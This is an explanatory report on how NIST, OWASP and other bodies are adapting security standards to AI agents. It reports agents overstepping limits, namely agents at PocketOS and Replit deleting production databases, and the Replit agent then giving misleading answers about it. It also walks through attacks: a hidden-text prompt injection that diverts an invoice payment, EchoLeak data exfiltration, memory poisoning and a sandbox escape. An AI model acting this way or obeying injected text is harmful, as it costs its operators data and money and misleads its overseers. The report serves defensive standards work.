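# How security standards are being extended to AI agents: identity, delegation, tool calls, orchestration and autonomy

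## What AI agents are and who writes security standards for them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, with access to outside software and limited human supervision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, has been trying since early 2026 to get common standards written for such systems. NIST wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents already work for hours unattended, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. These tasks require access to accounts, files and money, and most of the rules organisations use to grant such access predate agents. Security standards (catalogues of safeguards, technical protocols and lists of known attacks) were developed for human employees and for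 programs that do what their code specifies. Since 2025, several of the bodies that write these standards have been extending them to agents, and much of that work is still in draft.

### The agent loop

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This division matters for security because a language model only produces text. The scaffolding, an ordinary program, carries out the actions specified in that text, such as opening a mailbox or moving money.

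An agent works in a loop. The scaffolding assembles a block of text called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces the next step. This is often a tool call, a structured request to outside software such as a database query or a payment. The scaffolding recognises the format, sends the request under some credential and adds the reply to the context. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the scaffolding reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

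Anything that enters the context, including a reply from a website that nobody in the organisation has ever looked at, can therefore influence every later step. But a conventional program always runs between the model's request and its effect. An organisation can put a fixed rule in that program, such as no payments to new accounts, which will hold whatever text the model produces.

Larger tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator, which may be a program or a lead agent, splits the task, assigns the parts to agents and tools, and combines the results. Each agent runs its own loop over its own context. This lets the organisation limit each agent's access, since an agent that only reads mail does not need a payment credential. But agents usually pass text to one another as summaries, which drop most of the evidence of where a fact came from. After two such handoffs, an agent cannot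 tell whether an account number was sent in by a stranger or confirmed by the finance department.

### An invoice for 840 euros

In an invented example that combines these parts, an employee asks an orchestrator to pay a supplier's invoice of 840 euros. The orchestrator tells one agent to find the invoice in the company mailbox and another to pay it, using a payment tool that an outside firm runs. One of the emails about the supplier is from a fraudster, who has written in white letters on a white background that the supplier has changed banks and that the payment should go to the account listed there.

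A person skimming the message would not notice the hidden line, but the mail agent receives it with the rest of the raw text. The mail agent returns an amount of 840 euros, the supplier's name and the fraudster's account number, and the orchestrator passes these details to the payment agent. The payment agent calls the tool, and the payment firm checks the company's credential, finds it valid and sends the money.

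Nobody stole a password, and no program had a bug in the usual sense. The employee did ask for the payment, and the amount is right. A log that recorded only which credential made which call would show nothing unusual. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program in the payment agent's position, one that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on his behalf.

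The hidden line is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. The attack works because the developer's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's email all enter the context as one run of text, and the model has only learned tendencies for telling instructions from other text. Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, a method NIST's request mentions as "instruction hierarchy", but this makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Databases once had a comparable weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the typed text separately. Current language models offer no equally strict separation.

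So the attacker needs no access to the company beyond being able to email it. A web page, shared document, calendar invitation or tool's reply can carry the same kind of text. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A successful injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer but makes an agent take action, which is presumably why NIST restricted its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves.

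Agents can also go wrong without an injection. NIST's request covers models with planted backdoors, and untampered models that pursue a goal in a way the person who set it did not intend. For example, an agent told to clear all overdue invoices might pay one that the company is disputing, and a filter for hostile emails would not prevent that.

### What older frameworks took for granted

The fraudster's line gets past conventional defences partly because those defences rely on data looking different from instructions. An input filter checks for malformed entries or fragments of program code. A sentence about a change of bank is neither, and honest suppliers send the same sentence every week.

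Access rules also assume a known user, either a person with a login or a fixed service with its own account. Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials. When they do, nobody can tell what acted, for whom and with what authority, as Biometric Update noted in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The payment firm in the example sees a valid company credential, but it cannot tell whether the employee, the orchestrator or the payment agent made the request, or that a fraudster supplied the account number.

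Reviewers also expect programs to be predictable. They can read conventional code, test it, approve it, and count on the approved version to behave next month much as it did in the test. An agent given the same task on different days can take different steps. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request, says that traditional software executes predefined instructions, while agents interpret inputs and select their own actions, so an organisation must trust a system's judgment as well as its execution.

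In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the nondeterminism of agents as one reason why established practice needs additions, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They also advised operators to build controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is unusual advice for security guidance because the software exploiting the weaknesses is the organisation's own.

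Finally, an assessor of a conventional system starts by drawing a boundary and listing the components inside it. An agent may pick its tools while it runs, and some of them belong to other firms. In the invoice case, the poisoned text entered the company's boundary and the payment left it, and neither event was unusual. NIST asked respondents separately about an agent's interactions with people who are not its users, with web services and legacy systems, with machinery, and with other agents, all of which would be hard to cover in a single inventory.

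How badly this damages the older frameworks is partly a matter of opinion. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments on NIST's request for information. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement among commenters that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. The commenters were self-selected, and some of them, including Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, build the systems being discussed. Their agreement reflects informed opinion but does not test whether the adapted principles work.

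The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA show this adaptation more concretely. They open with ten technical measures, including least privilege (giving each agent only the access its task needs), a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Nine of the ten cite earlier security guidance. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of their task, which databases did not need.

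### Who writes the documents

No single body covers the whole invoice payment. One kind of organisation sets the standard for the company's internal safeguards, another defines the format of the tool call, and a third lists the attacks to test against. The table sorts the main bodies by what they produce.

| Product | Bodies | What it contributes for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Government catalogues and guidance | NIST and CISA | Safeguards to choose from, and advice on applying them |
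| Formal standards | ISO and IEC, which work jointly and worldwide; ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe | Requirements and guidance on which audits and certificates can rest |
| Internet and identity protocols | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), OpenID Foundation, FIDO Alliance | Procedures for logging in, proving identity and passing on permission |
| Open agent protocols | The projects behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) | Common formats for calling a tool (MCP) and for handing a task to another agent (A2A) |
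| Community threat lists | OWASP, a volunteer software-security project; MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation | Named attacks and weaknesses, with countermeasures |

The bodies work at very different speeds, and a document's label is a useful guide to how far to rely on it. ISO and IEC standards go through votes by national standards organisations and usually take years. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, but it has no standing as a standard and lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Agent protocols change whenever their maintainers issue a new version. NIST usually starts with a concept paper, then issues one or more public drafts before the final publication. For example, NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, the US government's main control catalogue. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists selections of controls for single agents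 and for groups of agents, but both were still proposals in October 2026.

NIST intends to leave some agent standards to industry and open communities. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three strands: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for community-maintained protocols, and research on agent identity and security evaluation. The NIST centre that launched the initiative has a page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists among the centre's tasks helping industry develop voluntary standards, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring US dominance of international standards in the field.

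### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Nearly all of these documents are voluntary for private companies when they are published. NIST, the NSA and CISA use the word "voluntary" in the first sentence of their October practices. Documents of this kind gain force later, through other sources.

Legislation is the most direct route. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act obliges US federal agencies to secure their systems, other than national security systems, according to NIST's mandatory standards. Those standards require agencies to select controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that is voluntary for private firms. Legislation can also reward companies for following a standard. Since 2018 Ohio has given a company a legal defence in data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and the statute names several from NIST and ISO/IEC.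 In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply by other means, but it must then show that they suffice.

When the government buys AI, an evaluation can decide whether a vendor makes the sale, even if no law requires it. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage. The evaluation is for USAi, a service that gives agencies access to AI models.

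Contracts reach furthest into ordinary business. The company in the invoice example could require the payment firm to hold a certificate against an ISO/IEC standard, or to bear the loss if its tool pays an unconfirmed account. Card payments show how strong contracts can be. The card companies founded an industry council that writes the security standard, and merchants follow the standard because their agreements with banks and payment processors require it.

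Protocols bind differently. An agent that requires MCP cannot use a tool that does not support it, so anyone who wants the connection must adopt the format. However, they only have to implement what the other side checks. If a protocol makes a security feature optional, two systems can connect without it.

Professional advice may also give the October practices more weight. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by lawyers for The National Law Review, presents them as the first incident "playbook" for frontier AI. After a costly failure, a court or insurer could use such a document as a measure of reasonable care, though it is unclear whether any will.

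### From "AI" to "SI" in US federal documents

Anyone looking for the American documents now has to search for both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) and printed in full by Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. To the extent the law permits, federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. They need not alter regulations, contracts or historical documents issued earlier. The order applies only to the executive branch, so it does not bind ISO, the IETF or OWASP.

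The new term covers the same technology as before, because the order adopts the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That may still change, since Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, which ran out on 28 November, to propose legislation with a new definition. The term could mislead readers because scientists use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human beings at every task, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Federal guidance on "SI agents" still concerns ordinary AI agents. NIST's definition of an agent system in January 2026 and the one it published with the NSA and CISA in October are almost word for word the same, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

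Several bodies and projects have changed names as a result, some for the second time. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now CAISSI. Its consortium of companies and universities dropped "Safety" from its title in May 2026, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and by October it appeared as the NIST SI Consortium in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The NSA contributed to the October practices through its Super Intelligence Security Center. On 20 October NIST renamed the SP 800-53 overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS, but kept the old name on documents it had already issued.

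The changeover is inconsistent even within a single website. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general topic page, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*. One of the first links on that page leads to the AI Risk Management Framework, which keeps its old name.

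## Adapting a government control catalogue to agents

NIST is trying to secure agents by adding to SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, instead of writing a separate framework. A control is a safeguard that a framework requires or recommends. SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand, counting optional extensions called control enhancements, in 20 families such as access control (AC) and audit and accountability (AU). NIST wrote nearly all of these controls before companies were running agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public how well they apply to agents.

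### The request for information

NIST took comments from 8 January to 9 March 2026 under docket NIST-2025-0035. It grouped its questions under five headings: threats, security practices, ways to assess a given system, ways to limit and monitor the places where an agent acts, and priorities for government and research. Some questions were narrow, such as how well operators can roll back an agent's unwanted actions and which disclosures about a system might create new vulnerabilities if made public. NIST did not want comments on the use of agents as weapons in cyberattacks.

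The important question for SP 800-53 was 2(e), one of nine that NIST asked busy respondents to answer first. In it, NIST asked which existing guidelines and frameworks are most relevant to agents, how far developers and operators have adopted them, what hinders adoption, and whether some established practices are inappropriate for agents.

Wallsten and Lam's review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that the most common position in the more than 80 substantive comments was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, not build a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi took this view, as did two trade associations, ITI (technology companies) and USTelecom (network operators), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wanted agent-specific additions to SP 800-53 and to NIST's related documents on AI risk, general cybersecurity and secure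 software development.

The reasons for adapting SP 800-53 are mostly practical. NIST pointed out in *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page on its overlay project, that many organisations already apply SP 800-53 controls and have people and procedures to assess them. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), both NIST staff members, argued in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any other software, and that assessors can reuse NIST's existing assessment guide. A new framework would need new assessors, and federal agencies would have to run it alongside SP 800-53, which the law requires them to use. Amazon and Microsoft also have a commercial reason, because both sell cloud services to federal agencies under FedRAMP, an authorisation programme based on SP 800-53, and have already paid to meet its requirements.

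Other commenters were more concerned with how strict NIST's framework would be than with which one it used. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. In NIST's analysis of the comments, Riggs and colleagues reported wide agreement that security worries are slowing adoption, and requests for the government to offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. NIST had by then launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers many of the same topics.

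### Whether permissions are enough

The case against extending the catalogue begins with the fact that a permission determines which systems and functions an agent can reach, but not what the agent does with them. Suppose the company in the invoice example gives its payment agent a separate credential, blocks every tool except the payment tool and logs every call. The agent can still pay a disputed invoice, pay the same invoice twice or send 840 euros to the fraudster, because it has permission to pay invoices.

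An accounts clerk has the same latitude. Employers accept this because clerks fear dismissal and prosecution, notice when something looks odd, and process perhaps a few dozen invoices a day. Agents are not deterred by such penalties and work much faster, and many copies of one model may respond to the same hidden instruction in the same way. On this view, the older frameworks always had a gap that human judgment and slowness filled, and adding a note about agents to each control will not fill it.

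Several commenters made versions of this argument. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete", because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour, and proposes behavioural safety as a separate security domain. Piller (2026), in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, describes perimeter access controls as structurally insufficient for agents that work across time, tools and chains of delegation. Mackoul (2026), writing for the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for US computing researchers, says in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cybersecurity problems.

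NIST has conceded part of this. Its request covered models that threaten security through their behaviour even when no one has tampered with them, and it is considering separate incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The developers of the most capable models also want more than permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists resistance to prompt injection and reliability in high-stakes work as separate needs, and recommends that NIST develop repeatable ways to measure both. Critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, more than present agents achieve, according to Wallsten and Lam's summary of research at Princeton University. Even at 99.9%, an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month would get about ten wrong, and all ten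 payments could be within its permissions.

There is less evidence for the stronger claim that no infrastructure control could prevent such harm. The Box Commons cited court rulings, insurance exclusions and state laws. These indicate that judges, insurers and legislators take the problem seriously, but they are not tests of any control.

Supporters of extension can reply that permissions can be more specific. The payment tool can refuse to pay any account missing from the supplier records, any invoice number that has already been paid, and any invoice that someone has marked as disputed. Each of these is a permission rule that an ordinary program enforces outside the model. According to Wallsten and Lam, Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one such layer of fixed rules. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank,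 gave a reason not to leave enforcement to the model, citing attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

NIST took the same position in October 2026 in its design tenets for agent identity, which come from a separate project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The tenets separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", as Biometric Update reported.

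Some serious agent failures are ordinary access control failures. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. The chief executive is an interested party, but if that account is right, narrower access and a confirmation step, both much older than agents, would have saved the data.

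This reply works only where somebody can write the rule in advance. If the employee knows about the dispute but never recorded it, the payment tool has nothing to check. A coding assistant is harder to constrain than a payment agent because no short list of rules separates good edits from bad ones. Extending the catalogue therefore works best for narrow tasks with checkable outcomes. For open-ended work, the objectors are right that somebody has to measure how the agent behaves. That is a weak reason to abandon SP 800-53, which already contains controls for monitoring, penetration testing and fail-safe operation. However, those controls need agreed measures of agent behaviour, which do not yet exist.

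### Standards as a barrier to entry

Wallsten and Lam doubt that extending a public catalogue will stay neutral between companies. They worry about what happens when NIST picks a design. Several companies are promoting their own approaches to agent identity, and if NIST adopted one, every other company would have to build against it. The winner would gain a lasting advantage, and the standard could become a barrier to entry. They see the same danger in certification schemes and in any mandatory enforcement layer. They do not think any one firm is about to capture the process, because the comments came from model developers, cloud platforms, identity vendors and makers of monitoring tools, and no single layer of that market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework.

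Wallsten and Lam think making the framework voluntary would not remove the problem, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt such documents as their benchmark. Only one commenter, a developers' association called ACT, directly raised the effect on competition. It warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers. Wallsten and Lam present these concerns as a question for NIST to examine and do not estimate the cost.

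SP 800-53 controls mostly state a result, such as unique identification of a service, and let the organisation choose the product. This gives some protection against dependence on one vendor, but the guidance attached to the controls could bring that risk back. If an overlay for agents named one vendor's token format as the way to satisfy an identity control, assessors would probably start to expect that format, even if the control allowed others.

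### How an overlay is made

An overlay is a set of controls selected from an existing catalogue and adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin announcing its AI overlay project, adds that an overlay is fully specified and comes from tailoring a baseline, which is a ready-made selection of controls. NIST publishes low, moderate and high security baselines for systems whose failure would have limited, serious or severe effects, respectively. In the overlay project, called COSIS since October 2026, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline and has a working security programme around it.

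The method that Pillitteri and Vassilev presented has four steps: describing a use case, assessing its particular security risks, selecting and tailoring controls to manage those risks, and comparing the selected controls with those already in place. Their worked example was model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it misbehaves. They listed eleven possible controls against it, including least privilege, control over configuration changes, integrity checks and supply chain controls. In the final step, an organisation checks which of these it already applies to the model itself, since a control that protects the payroll database may not cover the model's files.

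An overlay can tailor controls by filling in the blanks that many of them contain, called organisation-defined parameters, for details such as how often a review takes place. It can also reword a control, add enhancements from outside the baseline, substitute another safeguard where the original will not work, or add guidance on what a control means for the technology in question.

In practice NIST has relied mainly on guidance. Its January 2026 outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, contains eleven sample controls, six of them from outside the moderate baseline. NIST added new discussion to all eleven but did not change the wording of any control. It suggested a parameter value for only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. NIST proposed scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline,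 and at further intervals that the organisation sets according to risk.

Overlays are optional. NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations may borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like.

### Least privilege for the payment agent

The following illustration applies this method to the payment agent. It is not NIST text, because NIST has not published any controls for its agent overlays.

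The company starts from the moderate baseline, which includes the least-privilege control, AC-6. This control limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access they need for their assigned tasks. The payment agent is such a process, so the wording of the control can stay as it is. NIST's outline for predictive AI likewise applies least privilege to AI agents as well as to people, and it recommends considering unique, unshared identities for automated services.

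The company next selects its controls. The baseline already includes the enhancement AC-6(7), which requires the organisation to review privileges periodically and remove those no longer needed. The company adds AC-6(8), which is in none of the three baselines and prevents named software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. In the invoice example, the employee might be allowed to approve payments of up to 1,000 euros, while the company's credential with the payment firm has no limit. Without AC-6(8), anyone who can give the agent a task can use that credential's full authority.

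AC-6 has no blanks to fill in, but its enhancements do. For AC-6(7), the company must state whose privileges it reviews and how often. A yearly review may be enough for staff. For the payment agent, the company follows the pattern NIST used for vulnerability scanning and requires a review every 30 days and after any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. For AC-6(8), the company names the software the enhancement covers, including any agent that the payment agent starts.

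Most of the adaptation is in the guidance, because "necessary" access for a clerk lasts as long as she holds the job, while the payment agent needs authority for only one task. The guidance could therefore limit the agent to a single payment against one invoice number, for no more than the invoiced amount, to the account already in the supplier record. This authority would expire when the task ends. The guidance would also bar any agent that reads email from changing supplier records. It would require the payment tool, or a gateway in front of it, to enforce these limits, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions is text in its context that it may not follow.

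Even with these limits, the hidden line in the email can mislead the mail agent, and the payment agent may request a transfer to the fraudster. If it does, the tool rejects the transfer because the account differs from the supplier record. The safeguard fails if the fraudster also persuades a clerk to update the record, and it doesn't catch a disputed invoice that lists the correct account.

The last step is to compare this with what the company has. The company may find that AC-6 works well for employees, who each have a login, but that the payment agent uses a credential that the whole finance department shares. If the payment firm's tool cannot limit a request to one account, the company needs a substitute under its own control, such as the gateway.

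Three more controls would need work before they covered the same payment. The entries are again illustrations.

| Control | Included from | What the company would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Moderate baseline | Email text may supply an invoice number and an amount, but never the account to be paid |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | No baseline | The orchestrator, mail agent and payment agent each prove their own identity before they connect to anything |
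| AU-10, non-repudiation | High baseline only | Every payment leaves evidence that ties the employee's request to the orchestrator's assignment and the agent's call |

AC-4 is the hardest of the three to apply because a language model's output doesn't carry labels showing where its data came from, as data in conventional software can. The company therefore has to enforce the rule outside the model, for instance by having the tool fetch the account number from the record and ignore any number the agent supplies.

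IA-9 and AU-10 are outside the moderate baseline, so a company that meets all of NIST's assumptions for COSIS may have neither. An agent overlay would have to add them. None of the three controls in the table is among the roughly 60 that NIST listed as candidates for predictive AI. This is understandable, because a predictive model scores a résumé or forecasts a breakdown and does not itself send money. The agent volume will therefore need its own selection of controls.

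Some of NIST's guidance will not transfer to agents. For SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. That can work for a model that takes in sensor readings, but not for an agent that reads prose, such as a false notice about a change of bank.

### From concept paper to missing drafts

NIST (2025) released the concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. At the time, NIST aimed to publish a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025, and to work on the use cases one by one.

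January 2026 brought an annotated outline instead of a draft. NIST prepared it for a workshop on 14 January and took early feedback until 13 February. The outline narrowed the predictive use case from four business examples to two, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. It also set out a series of five reports in their planned order of release:

| Report | Subject | Planned draft | Stage in early December 2026 |
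|---|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | April to June 2026 | Outline |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | April to June 2026 | Outline with sample controls |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Later in 2026 or 2027 | Proposed |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Later in 2026 or 2027 | Proposed |
| NISTIR 8605D | Single agents and multiple agents | Later in 2026 or 2027 | Proposed |

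NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed, but the project is well behind schedule. On 2 December 2026, the newest document on NIST's project page was still the January outline, although the deadline for the first two drafts had passed five months earlier. The page's latest announcement, from October, was about the change of name. NIST has not explained the delay or given new dates there.

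The agent volume comes last, so every delay to the earlier ones may push it back as well. One argument for that order is that predictive AI is older and better understood, and the generative AI volume should deal with prompt injection before NIST has to apply the same ideas to systems that act. But companies are deploying agents now. In a survey cited by IT Brew, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 65% of enterprises had had at least one incident involving an agent, though that figure does not measure how many of the incidents an overlay would have prevented. David Soto, head of security at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that government efforts were "barely starting". Like most of those who commented to NIST, he recommended modifying existing policies to state what applies when an agent does the work.

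Another catalogue has been extended to agents more quickly. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, publishes a shorter list of safeguards called the CIS Controls. In April 2026 it issued companion guides for language models, agents and connections through the Model Context Protocol. The Center's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* presents them as a way to cover all three without adopting a new framework. A catalogue can therefore be extended to agents within months. However, the Center wrote the guides with Astrix and Cequence, two companies that sell security for agents and their connections, and Wallsten and Lam's argument gives reason to watch for this kind of vendor influence.

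### The Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-218A

Two other NIST documents cover parts of the subject while the overlays are pending. The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and a profile states which of them matter most in a given setting. NIST issued a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe its three areas as securing AI in the enterprise (which NIST calls Secure), using AI to defend the enterprise (Defend), and protecting the enterprise from attackers who use AI (Thwart).

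An agent can fall under more than one of them. A company that lets an agent disconnect infected computers is using AI for defence, but it also has a new system that can disconnect computers. The profile brings both to the same manager's attention. It is higher-level than an overlay, though. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes the profile as strategic and the overlays as focused on implementation. For instance, one outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. A manager can conclude that the payment agent needs an identity, but an engineer would still need IA-9, with its blank filled in, to know which connections require proof of that identity.

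SP 800-218A concerns the model inside the agent. NIST published it in 2024 as a supplement to its general guidance on secure software development. It is meant for organisations that produce AI models, build systems from them or buy those systems, and it covers protecting training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and checking the integrity of data before training. These practices are relevant to planted backdoors, one of the risks in NIST's request for information. If the model supplier in the invoice example can document well that it follows SP 800-218A, the company has some reassurance that nobody tampered with the model.

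SP 800-218A does not cover the hidden line in the email, because it excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. The line arrives during operation, and the model that receives it may be exactly as its developer intended. NIST plans to connect development and operation in its overlay for developers, NISTIR 8605C. It proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, so that developers can manage these risks through their existing procedures. NIST has not published a draft of the overlay.

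### Gaps in the agent use cases

NIST's concept paper gives two examples for its single-agent use case and one multi-agent example, according to a recap by Abaya of the technology consultancy Pellera. The first single agent is an office assistant that can read a user's email, files and calendar, create appointments and submit requests to the IT department. The second is a coding assistant that edits an organisation's software, runs tests, browses the web and helps with deployment. The multi-agent example is an expense system in which agents extract data from receipts, check claims against company policy and send approved claims for payment.

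The expense system resembles the invoice example but is simpler in that all its agents work for the same employer. NIST defines multi-agent systems as agents "working in concert" that cooperate towards complex goals, which excludes agents whose owners want different things. For example, a supplier wants its billing agent to get early and full payment from the company's payment agent, and neither company can set controls for the other's software. NIST's request for information covered such encounters, as well as machinery and people other than an agent's users, but the examples Abaya describes do not centre on any of these. The overlays address organisations, so they also leave out agents that individuals run for themselves, for shopping or banking.

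The assumption of a moderate baseline does not fit every organization. A hospital or power company may run systems for which NIST prescribes the high baseline, and would have to work out the additional controls itself. A small company may have no baseline, so an overlay that lists only the additions for AI would omit the controls they build on. In January, NIST asked for alternatives to the assumption and said it would revisit it.

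The overlays also keep the usual aims of information security, since NIST describes their purpose as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The agent can pay a disputed invoice without leaking, corrupting or blocking anything. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed misaligned objectives among their example risks for generative AI, alongside prompt injection and data poisoning, but they developed a set of controls only for model poisoning.

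## Lists of agent threats and how they map to controls

A company can't choose sensibly from the roughly 1,000 safeguards in SP 800-53 until it knows which attacks it faces. Threat lists help by naming the ways a system can fail, giving examples and suggesting general countermeasures. They usually leave out details an auditor needs, such as the exact requirement, how often to apply it and what evidence would show it is in place. A control catalogue has those details, but it is organised by type of safeguard rather than by threat.

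A mapping links each threat to the controls that should reduce it. One control can reduce several threats, and most threats need several controls. The mapping also shows which threats lack a convincing control. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, links the ten risks in OWASP's list for agents to 41 controls. Linking a control to a risk only asserts that the control is relevant, so the company keeps a separate layer of pass-or-fail tests for systems.

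### OWASP's ten entries for agents

OWASP, the volunteer software-security project, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entries are labeled ASI01 to ASI10, after the project's Agentic Security Initiative.

Two entries concern the agent's goals and the information it relies on. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker's text gives the agent a new goal. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the initiative's co-lead, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and hidden text in the thread makes Copilot send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) lasts longer because the false text enters a store that the agent uses in later sessions. *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025) retells a scenario in which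 an attacker keeps feeding false flight prices to a booking agent until it stores them as true and approves inflated fares.

Tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) and unexpected code execution (ASI05) concern the agent's means of acting. In one example of tool misuse, a coding agent with permission to ping other computers can leak data through the address lookups that pinging requires. In Sotiropoulos's example of privilege abuse, a developer's assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores software, and leaks it to a lesser agent during a handoff. An attacker then gets the lesser agent to delete a private project. In his example of code execution, Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, ran a script following instructions on a web page. The script escaped its isolated environment and ran on the host computer.

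The supply chain entry (ASI04) covers third-party components, some of which the agent loads while it runs. One of Berenstein's examples is a server that posed as the email service Postmark and secretly copied every message to an attacker.

OWASP lists forged messages between agents and errors that spread among them as separate threats. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) includes an attacker registering a fake agent under a copied description, so that real agents send it their instructions. In a cascading failure (ASI08), the messages may be authentic. For example, a monitoring agent might mistake ordinary traffic for an attack, and the defensive agents that rely on it would then shut down the network.

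The last two entries concern the person overseeing the agent and the agent itself. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) happens when someone approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds authoritative. A rogue agent (ASI10) has departed from its purpose, either because it was compromised or on its own. Sotiropoulos cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

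These categories overlap because some describe a cause, some a means and some a consequence. Deletion alone appears under at least four of them. Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse is an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting valid records as "old", and his example of privilege abuse can end with a deleted project. Berenstein lists a coding agent that wipes production data under code execution, while the deletion of Replit's database is listed under rogue agents. Two analysts could therefore classify the same incident differently, so any count of incidents per category depends on who classified them.

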